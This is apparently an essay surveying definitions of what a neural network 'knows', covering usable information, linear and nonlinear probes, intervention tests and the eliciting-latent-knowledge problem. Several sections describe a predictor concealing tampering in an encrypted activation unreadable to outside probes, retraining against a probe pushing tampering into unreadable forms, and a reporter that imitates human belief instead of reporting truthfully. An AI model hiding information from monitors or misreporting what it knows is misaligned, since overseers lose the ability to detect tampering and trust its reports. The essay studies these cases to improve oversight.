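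Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference between mutual information and V-information with short videos of two moving handwritten digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and a method based on mutual information couldn't put the frames in order. They also tried a method based on V-information, with an image-prediction network as the predictive family. Nearby frames were easier for the network to predict from one another than distant ones, and the method recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

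Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, but V-information can differ greatly between the two directions. For example, cryptography relies on apparently one-way functions such as multiplying two large primes, which is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. If V contains all programs that run in polynomial time, the primes provide complete usable information about their product, but the product provides far less about the primes.

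### Two worked cases

In the factor example, the mutual information between N and Y is 1 bit. Let V contain the programs that could run in a practical amount of time. As far as anyone publicly knows, none of them does better than guessing, so H_V(Y|N) is about 1 bit, the same as H_V(Y|∅), and

I_V(N → Y) ≈ 1 − 1 = 0 bits

Unlike unrestricted decodability, V-information can distinguish between the three networks that read N. The network with random weights and the one that copies the digits both provide about 0 bits, while the one that computed Y and stored it in a single activation provides 1 bit, even to a linear probe. Most people would want this result. It assumes that V excludes programs that would work but that nobody knows how to find, which is a separate difficulty in deciding how to limit the decoder.

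Cryptography isn't needed to see a layer create usable information. Let A and B be two independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match. The decoder is a linear probe with a logistic output and the score s = w₁A + w₂B + b. When Y is 0, the probe's cost in bits is L(s) = log₂(1 + eˢ). When Y is 1, its cost is L(−s). Over the four equally likely cases, the average cost is

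¼ [L(b) + L(b + w₁ + w₂) + L(−b − w₁) + L(−b − w₂)]

The four bracketed quantities, one after each L, add up to zero whatever the weights are. L is convex (its graph curves upwards), so its average over several points is at least its value at the average of those points. The average loss is therefore at least L(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A probe with no input can achieve the same loss, so the raw tosses give a probe of this kind no usable information about Y.

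Suppose a network layer computes two activations from the tosses, h₁ = A + B and h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1).

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expression h₁ − 2h₂ is linear in the new activations and always equals Y. A probe with the score 20 × (h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5) has a loss of less than 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information has stayed at 1 bit.

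The result for the raw tosses depends on how the decoders express their confidence. A straight line can separate the case where both tosses are 0 from the other three, so a linear rule that predicts Y = 1 in those three is right three times out of four. If the family included a decoder that followed this rule and always reported 75 per cent confidence, it would obtain about 0.19 bits. The logistic probe can't do this, because its confidence has to increase with distance from the line, and the case the rule gets wrong is the one farthest away. "What a linear decoder can read" is therefore not a complete specification unless V also fixes how the decoders express their confidence.

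### Estimating usable information from examples

In practice researchers have a limited number of labelled examples and have to estimate V-information from those. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimate can't be too far out if V isn't too flexible. With n examples, and provided the logarithms of the decoders' probabilities all lie between −B and B, the error is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

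4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / n)

Here R measures how well the decoders in V can fit random noise in n examples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes about four times as many examples. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee and is hard to estimate when the variables have many dimensions.

The bound still allows systematic error. *Ordered V-information Growth* (Ghosh and Motani, 2025) shows that the standard estimate tends to be too high, even when V contains only simple decoders such as shallow neural networks. To see why, consider an extreme case in which a layer has 4,096 activations and a researcher labels 4,000 inputs by tossing a coin. A linear probe has more parameters than there are examples, so it can almost always fit the labels perfectly. The usable information measured on those same examples is about 1 bit, although the true value is 0.

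Their first correction is to repeat the estimate with variables that are independent of each other, which a researcher can approximate by shuffling the labels, and subtract the result from the original estimate. In the coin-toss case this gives 1 − 1 = 0, the correct value. But the correction can subtract too much if V is complex. If the labels had recorded something real that a linear probe could read, the probe would have fitted both the true and the shuffled labels perfectly, and the answer would again have been 0. Ghosh and Motani therefore make the correction for each of a series of families, from simple to complex, and keep the highest value. They prove that this gives a tighter lower bound on the true V-information than the standard estimate does.

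Researchers usually test probes on examples they left out of training, which prevents the most obvious overestimates. Scores on these examples tend to be too low, because a probe trained on limited data is rarely the best in its family.

### Why linear probes became the usual choice

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) provided much of the early justification for linear probes. Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers whose last layer is itself a linear classifier. Training therefore pushes the network to arrange its activations so that a linear classifier can separate the categories, and a linear probe on an earlier layer shows how separable they already are at that layer. Linear probes are also practical because training one is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Alain and Bengio compared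 probes to thermometers because they take readings throughout a network without affecting it.

They were aware that the exercise seemed pointless, because the data processing inequality implies that no layer can add information about the category. They illustrated their answer with a photograph of a lion, shown once as an ordinary picture and once as a page of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

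In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, a linear probe on the input got 99 per cent of test images wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31 per cent wrong. The error fell at almost every step between. Part of this fall may be due to the later probes having more inputs, rather than to the network's processing. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to one number, which left the first probe with three numbers per image and the last with 2,048. But the number of inputs can't explain why the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent over six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

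Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the definition. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random weights reduced a linear probe's error from 8 per cent on the raw images to 2 per cent. On this definition, the untrained network knows more about which digit is in the picture than the picture provides. Its layers do make the digit easier to read, but only because random nonlinear combinations of pixels give a linear probe more features to use. So limiting the decoder doesn't remove the need to compare a trained network with an untrained one.

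### The Othello network

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, without the rules or any depiction of the board. Even so, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

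Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. With small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes, the error fell to 1.7 per cent. The same nonlinear probes got about 25 per cent wrong on the random network, so the low error couldn't have come from the probes alone. The natural conclusion was that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

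In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network with probes that predicted whether each square was empty, held a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), or held one belonging to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares. When the probes instead predicted black and white, linear ones reached only 75 per cent in their tests and nonlinear ones 98.7 per cent.

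The two questions are related in the same way that defeats a linear probe in the coin-toss example. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even turn. Colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. A linear probe can easily tell whether a square is empty, but it can't combine ownership and turn to work out a disc's colour. About 53 per cent of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would score 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 77 per cent, and the best linear probes for colour scored 75 and 80 per cent in the two studies.

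"Mine" and "yours" are also the more natural categories for the network's task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has to predict moves for black and white alternately, under the same rules. That paper found the same linear representation of ownership in a separately trained network, and linear probes succeeded even with a single-layer network. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these categories by changing its activations. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predictions for the altered board had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

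*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models with a different method. In some cases the models matched moves to the right board positions with up to 99 per cent accuracy, although nothing in their training had linked the two. It is hard to argue that these networks know nothing about the board. Yet if a network knows only what a linear decoder can read, the original network knows who owns each disc but not its colour, and anyone who had tested only for colour would have concluded that it knew little about the position.

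A defender of the definition can accept this. The network's activations do make ownership easier to read than colour, and a measure of accessibility should reflect that difference. But it would be a mistake to infer from a failed probe that the network lacks the fact in every form. This mistake is hard to avoid because researchers must choose what to look for before they train a probe, and they tend to choose categories that seem natural to people. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often learn representations that are misaligned with the natural variables of what they model.

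Whether a representation is linear depends on which quantity it is taken to represent, and in some cases there may be no single right choice. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and contains a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between them. The neuron could be a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which the network needs because Newton's law uses it.

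The choice of decoder can also mislead people who want to be sure that a network doesn't know something. Some methods for making automated decisions fairer train a network to produce features from which an adversary, usually a second network, can't recover a person's race or gender. Xu and colleagues tested such features on three standard datasets. The kind of adversary used in training generally couldn't recover the sensitive attribute, but other kinds could. If the SmartVault's owner retrained the predictor until a linear probe found no sign of tampering in any plan, the predictor might have stopped tracking the tampering, or it might have started representing the tampering in a form that a linear probe can't read.

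## The view that a network knows what its own later computation uses

The third definition treats the rest of the network as the decoder. A probe is separate from the network and doesn't affect its output, which depends on how the later layers respond to the activations they receive. Under this definition, the SmartVault's predictor knows about tampering if the layers that produce the predicted footage use information about it, whether or not a linear probe can find that information.

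Many philosophers of mind think about content in a similar way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that they often take an internal state to represent something because of its causal role in a working system, which includes both what causes the state and what effects it has. On this view, a state can misrepresent the world. If a robot's hand closes on thin air, it is reasonable to look for an internal state that had the effect it would have had if an object were there. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, contrasts this view with measures of information. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image has as much visual information as before but reaches to the wrong side, and mutual information doesn't reflect that mistake.

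The definition has two versions. On the potential-use version, a network knows a fact if its next component could read the fact from the activations. The stricter actual-use version requires that changing the activations that carry the fact would change what the network does.

### What the next component could read

The potential-use version lets researchers choose the predictive family V without relying on taste. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that reads the activations. V is then the set of functions that this architecture can compute. This justifies a linear probe on a network's last layer, where the next component is linear, but not necessarily elsewhere.

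They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that have access to several words at once. If a transformer uses the grammatical links between words, it probably does so there. An attention head computes a score for each pair of words i and j from their activations r_i and r_j, and turns the scores into weights:

α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ (Q r_j)

w_ij = e^(α_ij) / Σ_j′ e^(α_ij′)

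K and Q are tables of numbers that the head learns. The probe was a new head with its own K and Q, trained to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. It gave each tree a probability equal to the product of the weights on the tree's links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. "Dogs bark", for example, has two possible trees, one with each word at the root. If their products are 0.72 and 0.08, the first tree has a probability of 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, and the probe's loss is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits if that tree is correct.

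An English sentence in their data carried about 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits (90 per cent) from BERT, and up to 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. An untrained transformer of the same design did not give this result. A more restricted probe, in which K and Q had to be equal, extracted at most 23 bits, so a researcher using that probe would have underestimated the information available to the heads.

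But V contains heads with every possible K and Q, while BERT has only the heads it learned. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own heads in place of the probe, none produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads may each use part of the tree, or BERT may not use the tree at all. Potential use is an upper limit on actual use, and it is a generous standard for knowledge because it can count information that the network would have to learn new heads to use.

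### What changes the output

Actual use calls for an intervention. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define it for a classifier f that makes an observation O of a world in which some state M can vary. The classifier uses M if there are two values, m₁ and m₂, for which

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

Here "do" means that somebody sets M to the value rather than waiting for cases where M already has it. This works for tampering, because a simulator could run the same plan with and without a thief. It doesn't work for the factor example, because nobody can change the remainder that N's prime factors leave without changing N, which might alter the output for reasons unrelated to the remainder. For facts like this one, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

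A common method is to copy activations from one run of the network into another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate it with addition. Adding 27 and 64 to get 91 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. Suppose certain activations record whether there is a carry. If a researcher copies them from the second problem into the first, the model should answer 81. Nanda and colleagues intervened in a similar way when they changed the Othello network's record of who owned a disc.

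Of the three networks that read N, only the one that computed Y and stored it in a single activation is likely to pass such a test, and it passes only if later computation depends on that activation. If it prints the digits of N and doesn't use the stored remainder, a linear probe would still recover Y perfectly, but the network wouldn't know Y on the actual-use version of the view.

### A value in scrambled form

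The opposite case, in which a network uses a value that no outside probe can read, takes a little more building. Suppose an early layer of the predictor works out a bit T, which is 1 if a plan involves tampering and 0 if it doesn't. The layer also takes a string of digits r that differs from input to input, and puts it through a function F_k, where k is a long key contained in the network's weights. It then passes on only r and

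s = T ⊕ F_k(r)

where ⊕ is the exclusive-or. Assume that F_k is a good pseudorandom function, so that no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses.

When there is tampering, s is 0 if F_k(r) is 1, and s is 1 if F_k(r) is 0. Over many inputs, s is 1 about half the time whether or not there is tampering. A probe trained on a million labelled examples could work out F_k(r) for those million strings, but this wouldn't help with new ones, where it has about 0 bits of usable information. A later layer that holds k can compute F_k(r), recover T as s ⊕ F_k(r), and adjust the predicted footage accordingly.

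It would be strange to deny that this predictor knows about the tampering, since its forecasts respond correctly to it every time. As with the encrypted message in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, whether the information counts as known depends on who holds the key. Baker and colleagues make the same point about encrypted files. They suggest that a person's retina might likewise represent the objects in view for that person, whose brain contains the decoder, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power.

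An intervention can detect the hidden value without the key. Researchers copy r and s from one run into another and check the forecast footage, which switches exactly when the two runs disagree about tampering. Anyone who has the whole network can read T this way by copying r and s into a standard run and seeing whether the forecast switches, which amounts to using the later layer as the decoder.

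The potential-use version gives a less clear answer. The family of all layers with the same architecture as the later one includes the layer that holds k, so in that sense the next component could read T. But a researcher who trained a newly initialized layer of that architecture on labelled examples would have no realistic chance of finding k.

Ordinary training gives a network no obvious reason to encrypt its own activations, so the case is mainly a test of the definition. But it isn't physically far-fetched. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform arbitrary calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it at any step. They add that it is too slow for many practical purposes, and that this may hint at why brains and neural networks tend to use simpler formats.

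### Where decoding and use come apart

Su and Zhang prove that a fact can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network's later computation doesn't use it. Let the activations be a pair of numbers (M, Z), with Z independent of M, and let the classifier's output be the sign of Z. A probe that reads the first number recovers M exactly, but changing M never affects the output.

They also prove that activations can carry information about M without allowing anyone to recover it. Let M follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network store only M². Any decoder g gives the same answer for M as for −M, so its answers are uncorrelated with M and its average squared error is

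E[(g(M²) − M)²] = E[g(M²)²] + E[M²] ≥ 1

A decoder that always outputs 0 does equally well. But here the sign of M is lost and can't be recovered, so a later layer couldn't use it either. The scrambled value is a better example of use without decodability, because the later layer recovers T completely.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also has an extra token, CLS, that gathers information from the whole image. They trained the network on pictures of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted perfectly. They then copied tokens between pictures in 20 pairs, and separately trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens.

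In one pair, the first picture contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. In the early layers, copying B's token from the first picture into the second changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's token also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A was already in the second picture, so by then A's token must have contained information about the rest of the first picture.

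| Token and layers | Linear probe's accuracy on the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Low but rising | Changes the answer |
| Object, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |

An overseer who relied on the probes would have looked for the count in the wrong tokens at both stages. But the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes had about 750 training images, and each token contains 768 activations, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the low accuracy. The object tokens also seem to have carried only partial information about the count. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from a picture of three objects into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. It is less surprising for the network to use partial information than to use an exact count that the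 probe missed.

In the other two rows, the count is easy to decode but seems to have no effect. The natural reading is that the network doesn't use those copies of the count. However, Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still writing information from the object tokens into the CLS token, in which case later layers could correct a count that a researcher had copied in. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results in language models and zebra finches. When researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, later components partly compensate. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes problems that soon disappear. An intervention may therefore have no effect because the network has a backup.

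The amount of activity devoted to a fact also does not show how much the network relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, a simple one and a complicated one, and got both right on new examples. The simple feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations of the layer just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5 per cent.

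### Knowledge that nothing uses

The actual-use version ties knowledge to action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) examines how far knowledge can be defined by action. Flint imagines a go-kart whose computer senses the track and plans each turn. As the kart enters a right turn, somebody freezes the world, swaps in a left turn and lets the kart continue. It will take the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, because it was set up for a right turn. Flint considers defining a system's knowledge of its surroundings as this loss of performance, averaged over many similar switches.

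The test works in a case where mutual information fails. A second go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course and carries on, while recording everything its sensors detect on a hard drive. The recording has a great deal of mutual information with the track, but the kart does equally well after a switch, so by this test it knows nothing about the turn. Flint's switch is closely related to copying activations between runs, since both methods create a mismatch between the internal state and the world or input, then look for its effects. Flint creates the mismatch by changing the world, whereas researchers who copy activations change the internal state.

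Flint rejected the definition because of a counterexample. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone has acted on the map, but anyone who had gone aboard would have said that knowledge was accumulating there. In a comment on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner replied that people count the map as knowledge because they expect maps to be legible to whoever might come across them. Steiner is defending potential use as the criterion, which has the drawback that whether the map is knowledge then depends on who might be around to read it.

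The SmartVault raises the same problem as the sunken map. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake. The predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal either way, so changing the predictor's record of the theft wouldn't alter the forecast. Under a strict test of actual use, the predictor would not count as knowing about the theft, though this is the kind of plan the owner is worried about.

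One answer is to count a fact as used if it would change the output in some other situation, for example if the thief's fake screen later ripped. Baker and colleagues allow for something similar, since an internal state can affect memory and influence behaviour much later or not at all. This covers most cases. If no footage ever depended on whether the diamond was real, training would not push the predictor to track this. It might do so anyway, and then we could say it knew whether the diamond was real only by counting potential use.

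### Beliefs and suppositions

Use may also be too weak a condition. In a post about ARC's project, Shiller argues that a system's beliefs are difficult to distinguish from its other representations. For instance, the SmartVault's predictor might represent a security guard's belief that the diamond is safe in order to forecast that he will stay in his chair. Changing that representation would change the forecast, so the predictor uses it, but that doesn't mean the predictor itself believes the diamond is safe. Similarly, a system can use hypothetical assumptions to compare plans without believing them.

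A more detailed intervention can often separate the two. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and recommend working out in advance which effects each hypothesis predicts. A representation of where the diamond is should affect the predicted view of the pedestal, while a representation of the guard's opinion should affect only the guard's predicted actions. But this test requires cases in which the guard is wrong. If the predictor also modelled an observer who was almost never wrong, such as another advanced AI with access to the same sensors, researchers might never find a case that separated that observer's beliefs from the predictor's own.

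### When any network matches any algorithm

The most serious objection is that tests of use can become as trivial as unrestricted decodability. Researchers rarely know in advance which activations hold a value, so they train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new variables. One of these variables is meant to represent a value such as the carry in addition. They swap that variable between runs, convert everything back into activations and let the network continue. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches what the hypothesized algorithm would produce under the same swap.

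*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof assumes that distinct inputs give distinct activations, so the map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. It also assumes that every output can be reached from every layer, so after a swap the map can produce activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, the map can carry out the whole algorithm itself. For example, it could factor N and make a network that had only copied the digits appear to use Y.

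Their experiments suggest that such maps can be learned. In one task, a network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a complex enough map, a small network with random weights scored over 80 per cent, where guessing would score 50. In another task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to predict "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and found near-perfect matches to the algorithm in untrained versions of every size they tried. The two smallest models never learned the task, even when fully trained. A model with 410 million weights began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map it matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

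One partial remedy is to test the map on cases it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score dropped sharply. A map that has found something real in the network should work for new names too. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The other remedy is to allow only linear maps, whose scores followed the 410-million-weight model's actual performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read this as support for linear representations, but admitted that they couldn't justify the inference formally. Allowing only linear maps also brings back the question of how to limit the decoder, which the third definition had seemed to avoid by letting the network do the decoding.

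Even linear maps can give false results, as the later paper on parasite features shows. Imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Somebody adds an activation g that records the subject's gender and has no connection to anything later. Another activation, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Suppose a sentence about a man gives g = −3 and n = −1, and one about a woman gives g = 3 and n = −1. A researcher's map replaces these with the combinations a = g + n and b = g − n:

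| | a | b | n = (a − b)/2 | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −4 | −2 | −1 | is |
| Woman | 2 | 4 | −1 | is |
| Man, with a copied from woman | 2 | −2 | 2 | are |

The swap makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural, although nothing in the model uses g. The map has connected two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output.

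Sutter and colleagues found what appears to be a real example in Llama-3.1-8B. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation located two dimensions that seemed to contain the carry in two-digit addition, and swapping values along one of them changed the answers as the algorithm predicted. But deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The same carry signal could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a genuine carry should not do. The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions, because other components might have compensated for the deletion. A successful swap by itself is also weak evidence that a network uses a fact, because the connection between the fact and the output may exist only in the researcher's map.

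## The view that a network knows what an honest reporter could say at little extra cost

Under the fourth definition, a network knows a fact if a reporter that uses its activations could honestly state the fact with little computation beyond what the network already does. We apply the same standard to people. Someone may have to picture their front door before they can say which way it opens, but we would still say they knew. A patient person could work out the twentieth decimal place of the square root of 2, but we wouldn't say they knew it before they started, because finding the answer takes much more work.

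This definition handles some cases better than the others do. In the scrambled-value example, a later layer of the predictor holds the key to a hidden record of tampering. A reporter could include a copy of that layer with almost no extra computation, so the predictor knows about the tampering even though no outside probe can find it. In the factor example, if the network computed Y and stored it in one activation, a reporter could read it from there, whether or not anything later used the result. If the network had only copied the digits of N, the reporter would have to find Y itself, which as far as anyone publicly knows would take vastly more computation than copying digits.

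This definition is reconstructed from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano and colleagues offer criteria for recognising clear cases of knowledge but do not define it. The idea of a small extra cost comes from how they state their problem.

### The problem statement and the criteria

The problem starts with a network trained to minimise some loss, such as the error in the SmartVault's predicted footage. A solution must supply a modified network that produces the same kind of output and can then answer a question, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The modified network must run in about the same time as the original and predict about as well when nobody asks it anything. When it gives an answer A, there must be no alternative A′ that it unambiguously "knows" to be better.

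The limits on computation keep this last requirement reasonable. A network that has only copied N has no time to factor it, so it can fail to give Y without violating the requirement. But if the SmartVault's predictor has already worked out where the thief took the diamond, reporting the location takes little extra computation, so the requirement applies.

Several of the criteria rule out misunderstanding as an explanation for a wrong answer. The question must be unambiguously about something in the world, and A and A′ must be very different. People must roughly understand the fact's observable effects. The network must understand how people use the relevant words, and it must answer correctly where people can tell what is true, if doing so lowers its loss.

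The other criteria concern the knowledge itself. The fact must affect the loss, and some feature of the network's computation must be robustly correlated with the fact. That correlation must cause the network to achieve a lower loss. Finally, the feature must have helped in the case at hand, so that the network's output does much better with A′ true than it would have if A had been true.

The fake screen that later rips can meet all these conditions. One feature of the predictor's computation tracks screens across many plans and improves its forecasts of rips. For this plan, the forecast of a rip would have been badly wrong if there had been no screen. A reporter that denies there is a screen has clearly failed.

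The third definition requires that the network use a representation, and this adds that using it must lower the loss. A representation that only makes the forecasts worse meets the first requirement but not the second. The criteria help less if the thief swaps in a perfect fake diamond, because the swap makes no difference to the footage. Christiano and colleagues still think that a predictor very likely understands that the diamond is gone if it forecasts a diamond on screen because of the swap. This is consistent with the criteria, which aren't necessary conditions, but the owner then has to rely on intuition in one of the most worrying cases.

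The word "feature" also needs a narrower definition. If any function of the activations counts as a feature, every network that has stored N has one that is perfectly correlated with Y. The causal condition excludes such a feature only if the network's success doesn't depend on it.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

The definition of what a network knows would be circular if "honest" meant "says what the network knows". To explain what they want, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Each fills in the variables it can observe and infers likely values for the rest. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

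A direct translator converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the person's variables. It could search the points in space for the diamond, find it inside a robber's pack, and report that. A human simulator takes only the footage and the planned actions from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe. If the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, it reports that the diamond is safe.

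The two reporters agree whenever people can tell what happened. Those are the only cases people can label with confidence, so both reporters get the same score in training. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator does better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

Harder training cases help only up to a point. A human operator could secretly tamper with the camera, using one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, and then label the case correctly. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get the case wrong if the observer didn't think of that flaw. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred, would answer correctly in training and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

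Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what a direct translator should compute, or why one should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human model correspond to the same reality, so an honest translation goes from the predictor's variables to the things they stand for, and from those things to the human variables. That is a reasonable account of honesty, but a training process can't independently check what the predictor's variables stand for. It can measure the resources a reporter uses, so the builders tried to use that measure to pick out the honest one.

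### What translation costs in the Game of Life

At first sight, the direct translator seems smaller and faster than the human simulator. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason and has to run it to answer even one question, while the translator only looks up the answer. A penalty on a reporter's size or running time should therefore favour honesty.

A worked example in the 2021 report uses the Game of Life to show how this can go wrong. The game is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns behave like objects, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally.

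The predictor in the example models every cell. It considers possible histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with past observations, and uses the rest to predict new observations. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts by supposing there are objects. One type of object has size 5 and moves diagonally, and another has size 13 and moves straight ahead at twice the speed. People describe anything they find confusing as "active" or "stable".

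Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain type of object is at a given place and time. The direct translator stores the pattern of cells for that type and adds up the probabilities of all histories that contain the pattern there. The human simulator extracts the counts from each history, infers from them which objects a person would believe exist, and outputs that person's estimate.

Let the pattern have n cells. The translator has to store and check them all, so its size and running time grow in proportion to n. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that the size of these rules grows more slowly than n. They also assume that observations become coarser as objects become larger, so that the simulator's running time grows more slowly too. For example, suppose the translator uses n units of resources and the simulator uses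 1,000√n (both formulas are invented for illustration).

| Cells in the pattern | Cost of the direct translator | Cost of the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2,236 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

A penalty on computation strongly favours the translator for an ordinary glider, but for patterns of more than a million cells it favours the reporter that ignores most of what the predictor has computed.

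The example is a worst case, and real objects may be easier to handle. A diamond contains an enormous number of atoms, but they form a repeating lattice that a short rule can describe, and a translator could check a sample of them. Still, Christiano and colleagues need only one plausible case to show that the penalty isn't reliable.

The example is a stronger objection to using the penalty in training than to the definition. The predictor already computes every cell of the grid in every history it considers, so checking one pattern in each history adds little computation. It therefore still knows where the objects are by the fourth definition. A little extra computation is enough for an honest reporter to state where they are, but it is also enough for the human simulator, so the amount of computation alone doesn't show which of them is honest.

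### The builders' replies and the prize contest

The builder's best reply about running time is that a translator can reuse the difficult inference the predictor has already done, while a simulator has to do it for itself. If the training questions were hard enough, this saving might exceed the time translation takes, even for very large predictors. The breaker answers that the training questions might not be that hard, and that the hardest ones, such as those about an encrypted message, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of questions would work. They would also accept a weaker result, in which translation is merely useful to the fastest reporter. That reporter would then have to contain a translator, which researchers might be able to extract.

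Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it relies on. If the thief's screen rips near the end of the footage, a translator can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that it was stolen. A simulator also needs the later computation of whether people will see the rip. But suppose a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber takes it. In that case, a dishonest reporter can answer from an earlier point in the computation and receive a smaller penalty.

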